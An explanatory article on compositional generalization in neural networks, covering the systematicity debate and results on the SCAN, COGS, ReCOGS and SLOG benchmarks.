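# Familiar parts in unseen combinations as a test of generalization in AI models

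## What it means for a combination to be new

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows the word "red" and knows what a violin is can pick out a red violin without having seen one before. Linguists and philosophers have long considered this ability central to human thought. Machine-learning researchers test for it by keeping chosen combinations out of a model's training data and then testing the model on them. A *part* is the smallest unit that a test recombines, such as a word, an object, a skill or a mathematical function. A *combination rule* determines what the whole means or does, given its parts and their arrangement. The best-known benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, are about thirty years newer than the argument behind them. SCAN (2018) is a set of simple navigation commands, and COGS (2020) is a set of English sentences that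 a model must translate into formal statements of their meaning.

### John, Mary and the phrase book

Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of language *systematicity*. They wrote that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted knowing a language with memorizing an enormous phrase book, which can leave gaps that native speakers don't have. Someone who learned only some of the pages might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

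Fodor and Pylyshyn used constituent structure to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On their account, the first thought contains symbols for John, Mary and loving in a certain arrangement, so a mind that can build it already has everything it needs to build the second. They found nothing comparable in neural networks. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths according to what has occurred together. One unit may stand for "John loves Mary" as a whole, with no structural relation to a unit for "Mary loves John", so a network can have either without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that an engineer could always build both, but they objected that nothing in the architecture requires this, which leaves the systematicity of actual minds unexplained.

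The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Chalmers's objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would count against every neural network, including the brain and any network that implements a symbolic system. Kenneth Aizawa and others replied that a programmer can also write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that such a program is possible, but note that it needs an extra restriction to block the missing sentence, whereas the rules alone would produce every sentence. They also insist that the challenge was always about explanation. If some minds had a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a list of the four would be enough to produce their behaviour without gaps, but it would not explain why no mind has only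 three.

Benchmarks measure behaviour, so they can only partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may pass a test by using a shortcut, and that a model with well-structured internal representations may fail because another component spoils the output. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that the behavioural evidence from large language models is more favourable than the 1988 argument would suggest, and adds that people are also imperfect at rule-like recombination.

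### The conditions of a fair test

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give a definition in terms of sets. A combination consists of some parts together with the rule that joins them. Let P, R and C be the parts, rules and combinations in the training data, and P′, R′ and C′ those in the test. A compositional test then satisfies

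C ∩ C′ = ∅,  P′ ⊆ P,  R′ ⊆ R.

The training and test sets share no combinations, but every part and rule in the test set also occurs in training. In one example, a model must turn commands into sequences of actions. The training data include "jump twice after run", with the answer RUN JUMP JUMP, and "run and turn left", with the answer RUN LTURN. The test command is "jump twice and turn left", with the answer JUMP JUMP LTURN. The training data contain "jump twice", "turn left" and "and", but never all three in one command.

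The parts must be familiar because otherwise a failure may mean only that the model did not know a word, and the combinations must be new because otherwise a success may be plain recall. A test that meets both conditions can still be hard. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) describes a model that fitted its training images almost perfectly but failed on images that contained only familiar sprites (small picture elements) in new pairings.

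The definition applies only once someone has decided what the parts are. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, point out that compositionality is an empty idea until the parts are specified, since a whole expression can always be treated as a single part with its own meaning. This is one reason so many of the tests use invented languages or computer-drawn pictures, where the designer has written the parts and the rules.

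### Four colours and four shapes

Four colours and four shapes give 16 pairs. Suppose a designer trains a model on 12 of them and withholds four:

| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | trained | trained | trained | withheld |
| **blue** | trained | trained | withheld | trained |
| **green** | trained | withheld | trained | trained |
| **yellow** | withheld | trained | trained | trained |

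Each colour and each shape occurs in three trained pairs, so every part is familiar. The four withheld pairs are new combinations. A new picture of a red circle, in another corner or at another angle, would still show a trained pair, so it would not test generalization to new combinations.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, use this layout in a general form, with n values for each property and k trained pairs for each value; the table is the case n = 4, k = 3. They also show what kind of internal structure would solve the problem. Suppose a model represents each pair by a vector, a list of numbers, and that this vector is the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape. Then

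red circle + blue star − blue circle = red star,

and all three terms on the left come from training. Uselis and colleagues prove that with such additive representations two trained pairs per value are enough for perfect performance on all the others. Networks do not always arrive at this structure. In their experiments with image classifiers trained from scratch it emerged only when the training data contained many different combinations, and more images of the same combinations did not help.

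Image generators show a similar dependence on variety. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, on eight colours and four shapes. With three quarters of the 32 pairs in training, the models drew every withheld pair correctly. When shapes were combined with numbers of objects at the same coverage, the models got the shape right in only 10% of cases and the number in about 46%. These scores were low mostly because the models drew objects that touched and merged into one. Since the two tests have the same logical form, a test's logical form alone is a poor guide to its difficulty.

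### Unseen is not yet out-of-distribution

Researchers call data *in-distribution* when they come from the same random process as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they come from a different one. Whether the model has seen an item before is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse.

A designer might draw four of the 16 pairs at random for the test and train on the rest. If red star is among the four, the model has never seen it, but it was as likely as any other pair to end up in the training set, so it is unseen but in-distribution. Another designer might decide in advance that red never goes with star and generate the training images under that ban. The training process then cannot produce a red star, however many images she generates, so testing on it is out-of-distribution. The table would look the same in both cases. The contrast is plainer with natural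 text. If a million newspaper sentences are shuffled and a thousand set aside, nearly all of the thousand will be new to a model trained on the remainder, though they are ordinary newspaper sentences.

One can object that once the draw is over, the training images come from only 12 pairs, so red star has zero probability under that process. This is correct if the distribution is defined after the draw, and the literature does not use the label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) uniformly. Uselis and colleagues apply it to every withheld pair. Sethi and colleagues reserve it for values beyond the training range, such as a circle larger than any in training, and classify withheld pairs of familiar values as interpolation. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, say that whether a combination is OOD depends on which aspects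 of the distribution one considers. Anyone who calls a combination OOD should therefore say what differs, which has become a matter of dispute for models trained on the web.

How new the combination in the John and Mary example is depends on the training sentences. Vegner and colleagues illustrate this with a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A model trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only *weak systematicity* to handle "Mary loves John", because each word has already appeared in the same position. Wold and colleagues regard such a test as essentially in-distribution. *Strong systematicity* means handling the sentence when "Mary" has never been the subject of a training sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neural networks have clearly shown the weak form, but claims that they have shown the strong form have remained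 contested.

A test can be out-of-distribution to a greater or lesser degree. Wold and colleagues trained networks on two-part commands such as "run twice and jump", in which one of eight verbs never appeared in the first part. In the test, that verb always appeared in the first part. They varied the mix of verbs in the second part of the training commands, from the restricted verb alone to all eight equally often. Accuracy rose with the variety of the mix for each of the three standard kinds of network they tried. The test was out-of-distribution in every condition, since no training command had the restricted verb in the first part.

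### New words, new structures, greater length

In language, a combination can be new in more than one way. *Lexical generalization* means handling a known word in a known sentence structure where that word has not appeared before. Suppose "otter" occurs in training only as a subject, as in "The otter slept", and the test sentence is "Anna saw the otter". The model has seen many other nouns as the object of "saw", but never "otter".

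In *structural generalization*, the sentence structure itself is new, though it is built from known structures. A model might be trained only on relative clauses that belong to the object, as in "Anna fed the dog that barked", and then tested on "The dog that barked ate the bread", where the clause belongs to the subject. Each word may have appeared in the same position in some simpler training sentence, but the training data does not contain the full arrangement.

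*Length generalization* means handling inputs or outputs longer than any in training, for example a chain of six commands after training on chains of up to three. Hupkes and colleagues call this ability productivity and test it separately from the recombination of parts. The two are not completely separate, however. Vegner and colleagues suspect that a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word into a new syntactic position. If so, weak systematicity is never enough for length generalization.

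### What the model has met before the test

A neural network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. In the early tests, researchers started from random weights and trained the network only on the test's own data. A large model today first goes through *pretraining* on a very large general collection of text or images, mostly from the web. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, specific dataset, which in a compositional test would contain the training combinations. *In-context learning* leaves the weights unchanged. The tester puts worked examples in the prompt, and the model has to work out the task from them. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual practice for large language models, in which the examples in the prompt together cover all the parts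 of the combination under test. A model may also write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a *chain of thought*, and so deal with one piece of a combination at a time.

Pretraining makes it hard to ensure that training and test share no combination. The designer of a test controls the fine-tuning data or the prompt, but not the pretraining data. A pair that is absent from the designer's training set may have occurred many times on the web, so the model may answer correctly without recombining anything. Xu and colleagues call this *combination leakage*. Often nobody outside the developer can check for it, because the developer has not released the data. Even when the data are open, checking is hard. Wold and colleagues judge it generally intractable to track parts and their combinations through real-world text, which is why they worked with an artificial language.

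Leakage is not inevitable either. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, and most of the pairs in their table never occurred. They list "tiny seat" and "melted apple" among the combinations rarely or never observed. Such a count can show that a pair is missing from the captions, but an image may still contain a tiny seat that its caption doesn't mention.

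## A verb learned alone: SCAN

In the founding study, *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) trained recurrent neural networks from scratch on a small artificial command language, so they could list every training sentence and leakage from pretraining was not a concern. Their benchmark, SCAN, became standard, and much later work either reuses or disputes it. Its hardest test is based on a thought experiment in the paper, in which a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice".

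### Thirteen words and six actions

A SCAN command is an instruction in simplified English, and the correct answer is the sequence of actions that carries it out. The commands use 13 words: "walk", "look", "run", "jump", "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). A command can contain at most one "and" or "after", so the language is finite. There are 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer.

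Take "jump opposite left twice after walk around right".

1. "After" reverses the order of the two halves, so the actions for "walk around right" come first.
2. "Around right" means turning right and then acting, four times over: RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK.
3. "Opposite left" means turning left twice and then acting: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. "Twice" repeats what it applies to: LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.

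The answer is therefore RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP. If any of the 14 actions is wrong, the answer scores zero. The rules treat "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" alike, so anyone who can work out "run opposite left twice" and knows what "jump" means knows enough to work out "jump opposite left twice".

### Four splits of the same language

Each network had an encoder, which read the command word by word and compressed it into a vector, and a decoder, which produced the actions from that vector one at a time. Some versions also had *attention*, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's state at each word. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants and trained nearly all of them five times, with 100,000 presentations of a command and its answer in each run. The table gives the best average for each split.

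| Withheld from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| The commands with the longest answers | 20.8% |
| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split is in-distribution, and the networks needed little data to do well on it. One reached about 93% accuracy after training on 4% of the commands. But the test was easier than it seems, because even a training set with 2% of the commands contained every test phrase that has no conjunction. The networks mostly had to join familiar phrases.

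For the length split, the training set contained all 16,990 commands with answers of up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the other 3,920, with answers of 24 to 48. The decoder may have been stopping too early, so Lake and Baroni forced it to continue until the answer had the right length, and the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Its accuracy was still only about 23% on answers of 48 actions, compared with 96% on answers of 24, so early stopping explains much of the failure but not all.

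### Why "turn left" succeeded and "jump" failed

In both of the last two splits, the network is trained on one command only by itself, though very often (about 10% of all presentations), and on the full range of other commands. The splits differ in whether the command's action also appears in the answers to other commands. LTURN occurs in the answers to many commands that do not contain "turn left". For example, "walk left and jump left" gives LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. The decoder is therefore trained extensively to place LTURN among other actions, but JUMP occurs in training only as the complete answer to "jump".

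Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) later tested this explanation directly in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*. They changed the meaning of "jump" so that its answer was WALK in both training and test. The word "jump" still occurred only once in the training set, but WALK now appeared in many other training answers. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then scored almost perfectly.

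The encoder, which reads the command, also represented "jump" as unlike the other verbs, so nothing the network had learned about them could carry over to it. Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's vectors for different commands using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

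The network got 90% of the "turn left" test right, but its errors were also strange. In a typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. For example, it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

### The case that the networks had no rules

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked the ability to extract systematic rules from their training data. A rule in their sense contains a variable, as in

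translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x).

Once "jump" has a translation, it can replace x, and no further examples are needed. They remark that the training and test data are quite similar in "rule space". A system with such rules should get all the "jump" commands right or none of them.

Lake and Baroni anticipated the objection that little in the training set shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk"; the main clue is that both can stand alone as a one-word command. So they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They took this gradual increase as further evidence that the networks were not using rules, but granted that the networks' ability to generalize was powerful in its own way.

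A further objection is that a network that hasn't learned a word well can't be fairly tested on combining it with others. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, concede that the "jump" failure is arguably a problem of learning new words quickly more than a failure of compositionality. They designed splits in which every word was familiar. When they withheld only "jump around right" and kept "around right" with the other verbs in training, a network scored 98.4%. When they withheld "around right" after all four verbs, it scored 2.5%, although training included many examples of "around left", "right" and "opposite right". Adding commands that used "around right" with just one verb brought accuracy on the other verbs close to perfect, but it took about 64 such commands to reach 70% and 512 to reach the peak. These results are better evidence for Lake and Baroni's conclusion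 than the "jump" split, because an unfamiliar word can't explain the failure.

A higher score does not necessarily mean that a network has found the rules. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, trained a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together in a sliding window, and it scored 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right". Its errors did not cluster around particular words, which counts against their first guess that the network had learned only some of the rules, perhaps the one for "twice" but not the one for "thrice". For example, it translated "jump left after walk" correctly but not "jump left after run", though the same rules apply to both.

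### A test that weak networks can pass

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argue in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, because a model can produce an answer piece by piece, by moving a pointer along the command and counting repetitions, without any memory of the actions it has already produced. To show this, they cut the connection that feeds each action back into the decoder. Networks without this connection still scored 100% on the random split, and one scored 90.8% on the "turn left" split, compared with 59.1% for its intact version.

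They then reversed the task, so that the network had to produce a command that fits a given sequence of actions, and called it NACS. In this task, the correct next word can depend on the words already written. Four left turns can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so once the decoder has written "turn" and a modifier, the correct ending depends on which modifier it wrote. The damaged network scored 51.2% on the random split of NACS, compared with 99.8% for the intact one. No network scored above 0.3% on the "jump" split.

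This criticism concerns how much a good SCAN score shows, and it doesn't undermine the bad scores. Bastings and colleagues trained more carefully, stopping each run when accuracy on a validation set was at its best, but this raised accuracy on the "jump" test only to 12.5%.

Their retraining does more to weaken the supporting evidence. With eight added "jump" commands, the damaged networks reached about 99% accuracy and the intact ones with the same recurrent units reached 88% or 89%, compared with the original 38.3%. Adding a single command raised one network's accuracy from 12.5% to 58.2%. The slow improvement that Lake and Baroni reported was therefore partly due to how they had trained their networks.

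The same goes for a small translation experiment in the 2018 paper. Lake and Baroni added "I am daxy" to English–French training data, and their network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy", compared with all eight for the familiar word "tired". Bastings and colleagues got 70.8% on the "daxy" sentences and 62.5% on the "tired" ones. The new word was no longer harder than the familiar one, though eight sentences are very few.

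### More verbs, the same single "jump"

Patel and colleagues added new verbs to the training set, such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same grammar as "walk". Commands with these verbs replaced some of the original ones, so the set was no larger than before. "Jump" still occurred once, by itself, and the 7,706 test commands were unchanged. Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until both Transformers and recurrent networks were nearly perfect. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well on 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. The effect also held for verbs other than "jump". When ten verbs were each shown only in isolation, the best model scored 94.5%.

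Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, repeated the experiment with augmented training sets of different sizes. Their Transformer scored 3.5% on the original "jump" split, 77.4% with a twofold augmentation and 99.7% with a twentyfold one. Because the more varied sets were also larger, they ran a control for "around right" that held the amount of data constant, and greater variety alone raised accuracy from 73.0% to 96.1%. They explain the gain by arguing that a network that memorizes pairs of commands and answers has to store each new kind of example, while one that has learned the pattern behind them has almost nothing extra to store.

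Patel and colleagues found that the added verbs helped only if they appeared in many combinations. When most of them appeared in only one longer command each, the networks again did poorly. As the number of added verbs grew, the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, the similarity that had been missing in 2018.

In a further experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then trained it on the original SCAN data, which fully illustrates only three. The model generalized very poorly on "jump" if all its weights could change during the second stage, but nearly perfectly if only the word vectors and the output layer could change. Evidently, the frozen weights held something general about "twice" and "around" that worked for verbs they had never processed, and training all the weights on the narrow data destroyed it.

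### What the replies refute

The 2018 conclusion combines two claims. The first, that standard networks trained on the original SCAN data do not learn rules that extend to "jump", has held up. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that a small Transformer got about half of the individual actions right on this split but no complete answers, regardless of how its training penalized large weights. The second claim is that such networks lack the ability to generalize in this way at all. Patel and colleagues have the stronger argument against it, because the same kinds of network, with the same single exposure to "jump", succeed when there are enough other verbs.

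This doesn't show that the networks generalize as people do. Patel and colleagues say the tendency they found is weaker than in networks designed for the task. A learner with Lake and Baroni's rules would not need dozens of other verbs before treating a new one like the rest.

Coverage of the parts does seem to decide the result for ordinary networks, provided that coverage means more than having seen each part. "Jump" was in the training set all along. What counted was how many different words filled the places where "jump" would later appear. Wold and colleagues, who found accuracy rising with the variety of verbs in their eight-verb version of SCAN, measured that variety by its entropy,

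H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of training commands with verb v in the second half. H is 0 when one verb takes every such place and 3 when all eight are equally frequent. At a given H, it made little difference to the Transformer whether there were 3,000 or 6,000 training examples. The number also has its limits. At H = 2 the Transformer was close to 100% if all eight verbs occurred in unequal shares, and at about 80% if only four occurred in equal shares.

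Wold and colleagues also tested a network designed to treat all verbs as interchangeable, and it solved the task at every level, including H = 0. So the data determine success only when a network has to learn from them that verbs behave alike. In the specialized network, the designer builds in that fact and has to list the interchangeable words by hand.

On some tasks, good coverage is not enough. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small Transformers on chains of functions, each of which changes a string of letters and passes the result on. Accuracy fell steadily as the functions' positions in the test chains differed more from those in training, which fits the SCAN results. But when each function replaced letters according to its own random table, models trained to give only the final string scored zero on new chains,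 even on a random split, where coverage was good. Models trained to write out every intermediate string were close to perfect. SCAN is easier in this respect because the actions for "jump" appear in the answer to "jump twice and walk", whereas the final output of a function chain doesn't show the intermediate strings separately.

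## New words and new structures: COGS

SCAN has thirteen words and a very small grammar, so results on it may not carry over to ordinary English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) introduced a benchmark that is closer to ordinary English. Its sentences are also generated from rules, but they belong to types that make up 70–80% of the sentences in five collections of real English. A model must translate each sentence into a *logical form*, a formal statement of its meaning. COGS tests new words in known structures separately from new structures, and networks trained from scratch did far worse on the new structures.

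### One sentence and its logical form

For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct answer is

∗cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero.

1. "Hedgehog" is word 1, so x₁ stands for the animal, and hedgehog(x₁) states what it is.
2. "Cake" is word 4, so x₄ stands for the cake. The asterisk marks "the" as opposed to "a".
3. "Ate" is word 2, and x₂ stands for the event of eating.
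4. The term eat.agent(x₂, x₁) makes the hedgehog the one who eats, and eat.theme(x₂, x₄) makes the cake the thing eaten.

Kim and Linzen score by exact match, so one wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong. For "The baby liked the hedgehog", the answer is

∗baby(x₁); ∗hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄).

The sentence has the same structure as before, but the hedgehog is now the theme.

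### One training set with 21 gaps

Kim and Linzen sampled 30,000 sentences, put 24,000 of them in the training set, and kept the rest for validation and an in-distribution test. To the training set they added 140 isolated nouns and verbs with their meanings, and 15 *exposure examples*, one for each word whose use in training they restricted, for a total of 24,155 examples. "Hedgehog", for example, occurs in one training sentence, as the subject, and the name "Paula" occurs once, by itself.

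The generalization set has 21 types of test with 1,000 items each. SCAN has a separate training set for each split, but a COGS model is trained once and then tested on all 21 types.

Eighteen of the types test lexical generalization. Besides nouns in new roles, they include verbs in new forms, such as "A muffin was blessed" after training on "The crocodile blessed William". The other three test structural generalization. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The remaining two test deeper nesting, either of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") or of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table"). Training examples have at most two levels of nesting, and test examples have three to twelve.

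### The hedgehog and the cake

Kim and Linzen trained a small Transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All three scored 96–99% on the in-distribution test and 16–35% on the generalization set. Results varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. The table shows some of the Transformer's scores with one exposure example per withheld word and with 100.

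| New in the test | Example | 1 exposure | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hedgehog" as object | The baby liked the hedgehog | 31% | 86% |
| "cockroach" as subject | The cockroach ate the bat | 87% | 86% |
| "Paula" as subject | Paula sketched William | 0% | 24% |
| modifier on the subject | The cake on the table burned | 0% | 0% |
| clauses nested three deep or more | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced | 0% | 0% |

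More examples of "hedgehog" as a subject helped the network use it as an object. The cake sentence has no comparable remedy, because none of its words is rare or restricted. The training data contain no subject with a modifier. A Transformer with about five times as many weights did no better on the generalization set as a whole.

These results are from 2020, and the lexical scores have since improved. Other researchers soon raised the Transformer's overall score from 35% to 81%, mostly by changing how it encodes word positions and training it for longer. Later Transformers of similar size scored above 95% on "Paula" as a subject, so the zero in the table reflects how Kim and Linzen trained their network more than what such a network can learn. The structural scores hardly improved. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) collected results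 for nine models that translate one sequence of symbols directly into another, some of them pretrained. Eight scored 0% on modified subjects, and the exception had extra training data generated with a grammar. Yao and Koller also point out that length can't explain these failures, since the test sentences with modified subjects are no longer than the training sentences.

### How much of the failure is notation?

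A logical form is only one way to write down a meaning, and some of its details don't affect that meaning. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue that such details account for much of models' poor performance on COGS.

Models have to write each variable as three symbols, "x", "_" and a number, but the first two are redundant. When Wu and colleagues deleted them, a Transformer's accuracy on a name moved from subject to object rose from 74.4% to 91.9%. They attribute the earlier errors to a bias towards writing "x" where a name belongs, because "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the training answers and "Emma", the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. The deletion alone did not significantly improve the structural scores.

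Models struggle with more deeply nested sentences partly because the answers are longer and contain position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which made the examples longer without deepening the nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose well above the best published results, and they concluded that the earlier failures were largely due to length.

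The numbering also affects the cake sentence. A modified object comes late in a sentence, so modifiers in the training data always appear with fairly high numbers, whereas a modified subject has low ones. To break this link, Wu and colleagues moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences that contained a prepositional phrase. Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 18.6%. It reached 82.7% in a version that added a new kind of modifier to both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", and gave it the same label in the logical form as prepositional phrases. But that training set contains modified subjects, so notation can't explain all of the gain. When the new modifiers had their own label, accuracy was 24.7%.

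Wu and colleagues then built a revised benchmark, ReCOGS. It has no redundant symbols, numbers its variables at random, includes the longer examples and some fronted objects, and accepts any answer with the same meaning as the reference. On modified subjects, a Transformer scored 4.5% and a recurrent network 13.4%. The original notation may explain why the earlier scores were exactly zero, but not why scores on ReCOGS are still so low.

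Yao and Koller had already found evidence that the logical forms were not the only cause of the errors. They replaced the logical forms with a much simpler output, in which the model only labels each word's part of speech. Two fine-tuned pretrained models still scored 0% on sentences with modified subjects. A lookup table that gives every word its most frequent label scored 92%.

The Transformer architecture can also solve the task, so the difficulty is in learning the solution from these data. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) wrote a solution by hand in a programming language whose programs can be converted into Transformer weights. On a version of ReCOGS that keeps the original numbering, the program got 92.2% of the modified subjects right and everything else in the generalization set.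 A Transformer trained on the same data averaged 19.7% on modified subjects. Bruns had to add a rule that skips any noun after a preposition when identifying a verb's agent or theme. Without such a rule, "The cake on the table burned" can be misread as saying that the table burned, and Bruns found that the trained Transformer made errors of this kind.

### SLOG: seventeen kinds of new structure

Since only three of the 21 types in COGS are structural, a model can get a high overall score while failing all three. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends the benchmark to 17 structural types, 14 of them new, with 32,755 training examples and 17,000 test items. Many of the new types involve relative clauses and questions. A model may train on "Noah saw the cat that froze" and then have to interpret "The cat that froze smiled". Or it may train on questions about subjects and direct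 objects and then have to interpret "Who did Noah give the cake to?". The scoring ignores the order of terms and the choice of variable numbers in the model's output.

The best Transformer that Li and colleagues tested was pretrained and scored 40.6%. The one they trained from scratch scored 27.1%, according to the breakdown in Wei (2026), *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. A parser with built-in linguistic structure scored 70.8%, but it failed on every question of the form "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" because it could not represent the connection between "what" and "saw" across the verb "say".

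Li and colleagues also responded to the complaint about numbering. They added 100 free-standing phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training data, so that modifiers also occur early in the input and outside objects. The Transformer trained from scratch still got no modified subjects right. Its results on four related constructions suggest why:

| Test sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on a mat | 95.5% |
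| Emma gave a fish to a cat on a mat | 22.9% |
| Emma gave a cat on a mat a fish | 4.5% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0.0% |

All four sentences contain a modified noun in a role where one never appears in training. In the last two, "a mat" also stands between the verb and a noun that belongs with it. Models often took the nearer noun instead, the same error that Bruns had to prevent by hand. Distance isn't the only factor, since there is a gap between the first two sentences even though the modifier comes at the very end of both.

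SLOG also provides evidence that length alone does not explain why models fail on deep nesting. Its training data contain nesting up to two levels and at four, and the test covers three levels and five to twelve. Li and colleagues looked separately at the deeper test items whose answers were no longer than the longest training answer. The Transformer trained from scratch got 29.3% of these right for chains of prepositional phrases, 3.0% for clauses that follow one another and none for clauses embedded in the middle of others, as in "the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". It scored zero on longer answers for all three structures. It also got none of the items with three levels of middle embedding right, though it had trained on four levels. Length matters, as Wu and colleagues argue, but depth adds a separate difficulty, at least when the training data do not include their joined-up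 examples.

### Do the training data settle the answer?

A more basic objection is that the COGS training data doesn't settle which grammar a learner should infer. Every modifier in it is on an object, which fits equally well with a grammar in which any noun can take a modifier and one in which only objects can. Wu and colleagues note that real languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so the narrower conclusion is defensible. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) gives an example from English adjectives. We can say both "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but we can't say "the asleep cat" even though we can say "the cat is asleep". Someone who has heard an adjective only after "is" can't tell whether it can also go before a noun.

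Jabbar and colleagues compare two COGS tasks. In the easy task, a model must use names such as "Paula" as subjects and objects after seeing them in training only as isolated words. In the hard task, it must interpret modified subjects. A Transformer trained from scratch scored 0.98 on the easy task and 0.00 on the hard one.

On their account, the easy task requires a single inference, that "Paula" belongs with the other names. Those names occur in training as both subjects and objects, so after that inference nothing in the test is structurally new. The network can make the inference from the logical form of the isolated word, which has the same format for every name. To test this, they trained networks on a version of ReCOGS changed only to give "Paula" a logical form in the format of an intransitive verb. Accuracy on "Paula" as a subject fell from 0.92 to 0.03, and as an object from 0.81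 to 0.19. This is good evidence that the network relies on the format. It is only weak evidence of a flaw in the network, since a learner given a verb-like meaning for "Paula" has little reason to treat it as a name.

They also tried to make the easy task hard in the same way as the cake sentence. They restored the usual logical form for "Paula" but removed all names from subject position in training, and accuracy on "Paula" as a subject dropped to 0.22. But accuracy on "Paula" as an object also fell, from 0.81 to 0.40, even though other names still occurred as objects, so the missing position can't explain the whole effect. Part of it may come from the smaller training set, although they trained for twice as long to try to compensate.

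The reverse experiment made the hard task easier by adding subjects modified by phrases with "beside" to the training data. Phrases with "in" and "on" still modified only objects. Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0.04 to 0.87, so the network can use a modified subject once it has seen examples of them. But with this addition the structure is no longer new, and the network only has to extend it to other prepositions, which is lexical generalization. The experiment supports the diagnosis that the training data lacked the necessary evidence, but it does not show that a network can succeed without that evidence.

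Wei's 2026 system seems to have learned a rule that fits the training data but is not the one the designers wanted. It combines a pretrained encoder, whose weights stay fixed, with a component that learns from the SLOG training data how phrases combine. It scored 67.3% overall. In all ten runs, it got every item with a prepositional phrase on the indirect object right and every item with one on the subject wrong. For two item types with intermediate scores, Wei sorted the items by grammatical structure and found that the system had solved either all or none of the items with each structure. Lake and Baroni expected this all-or-nothing pattern from a system with rules. The rule appears to be that modifiers stand to the right of the verb, which is true of the modified objects in training.

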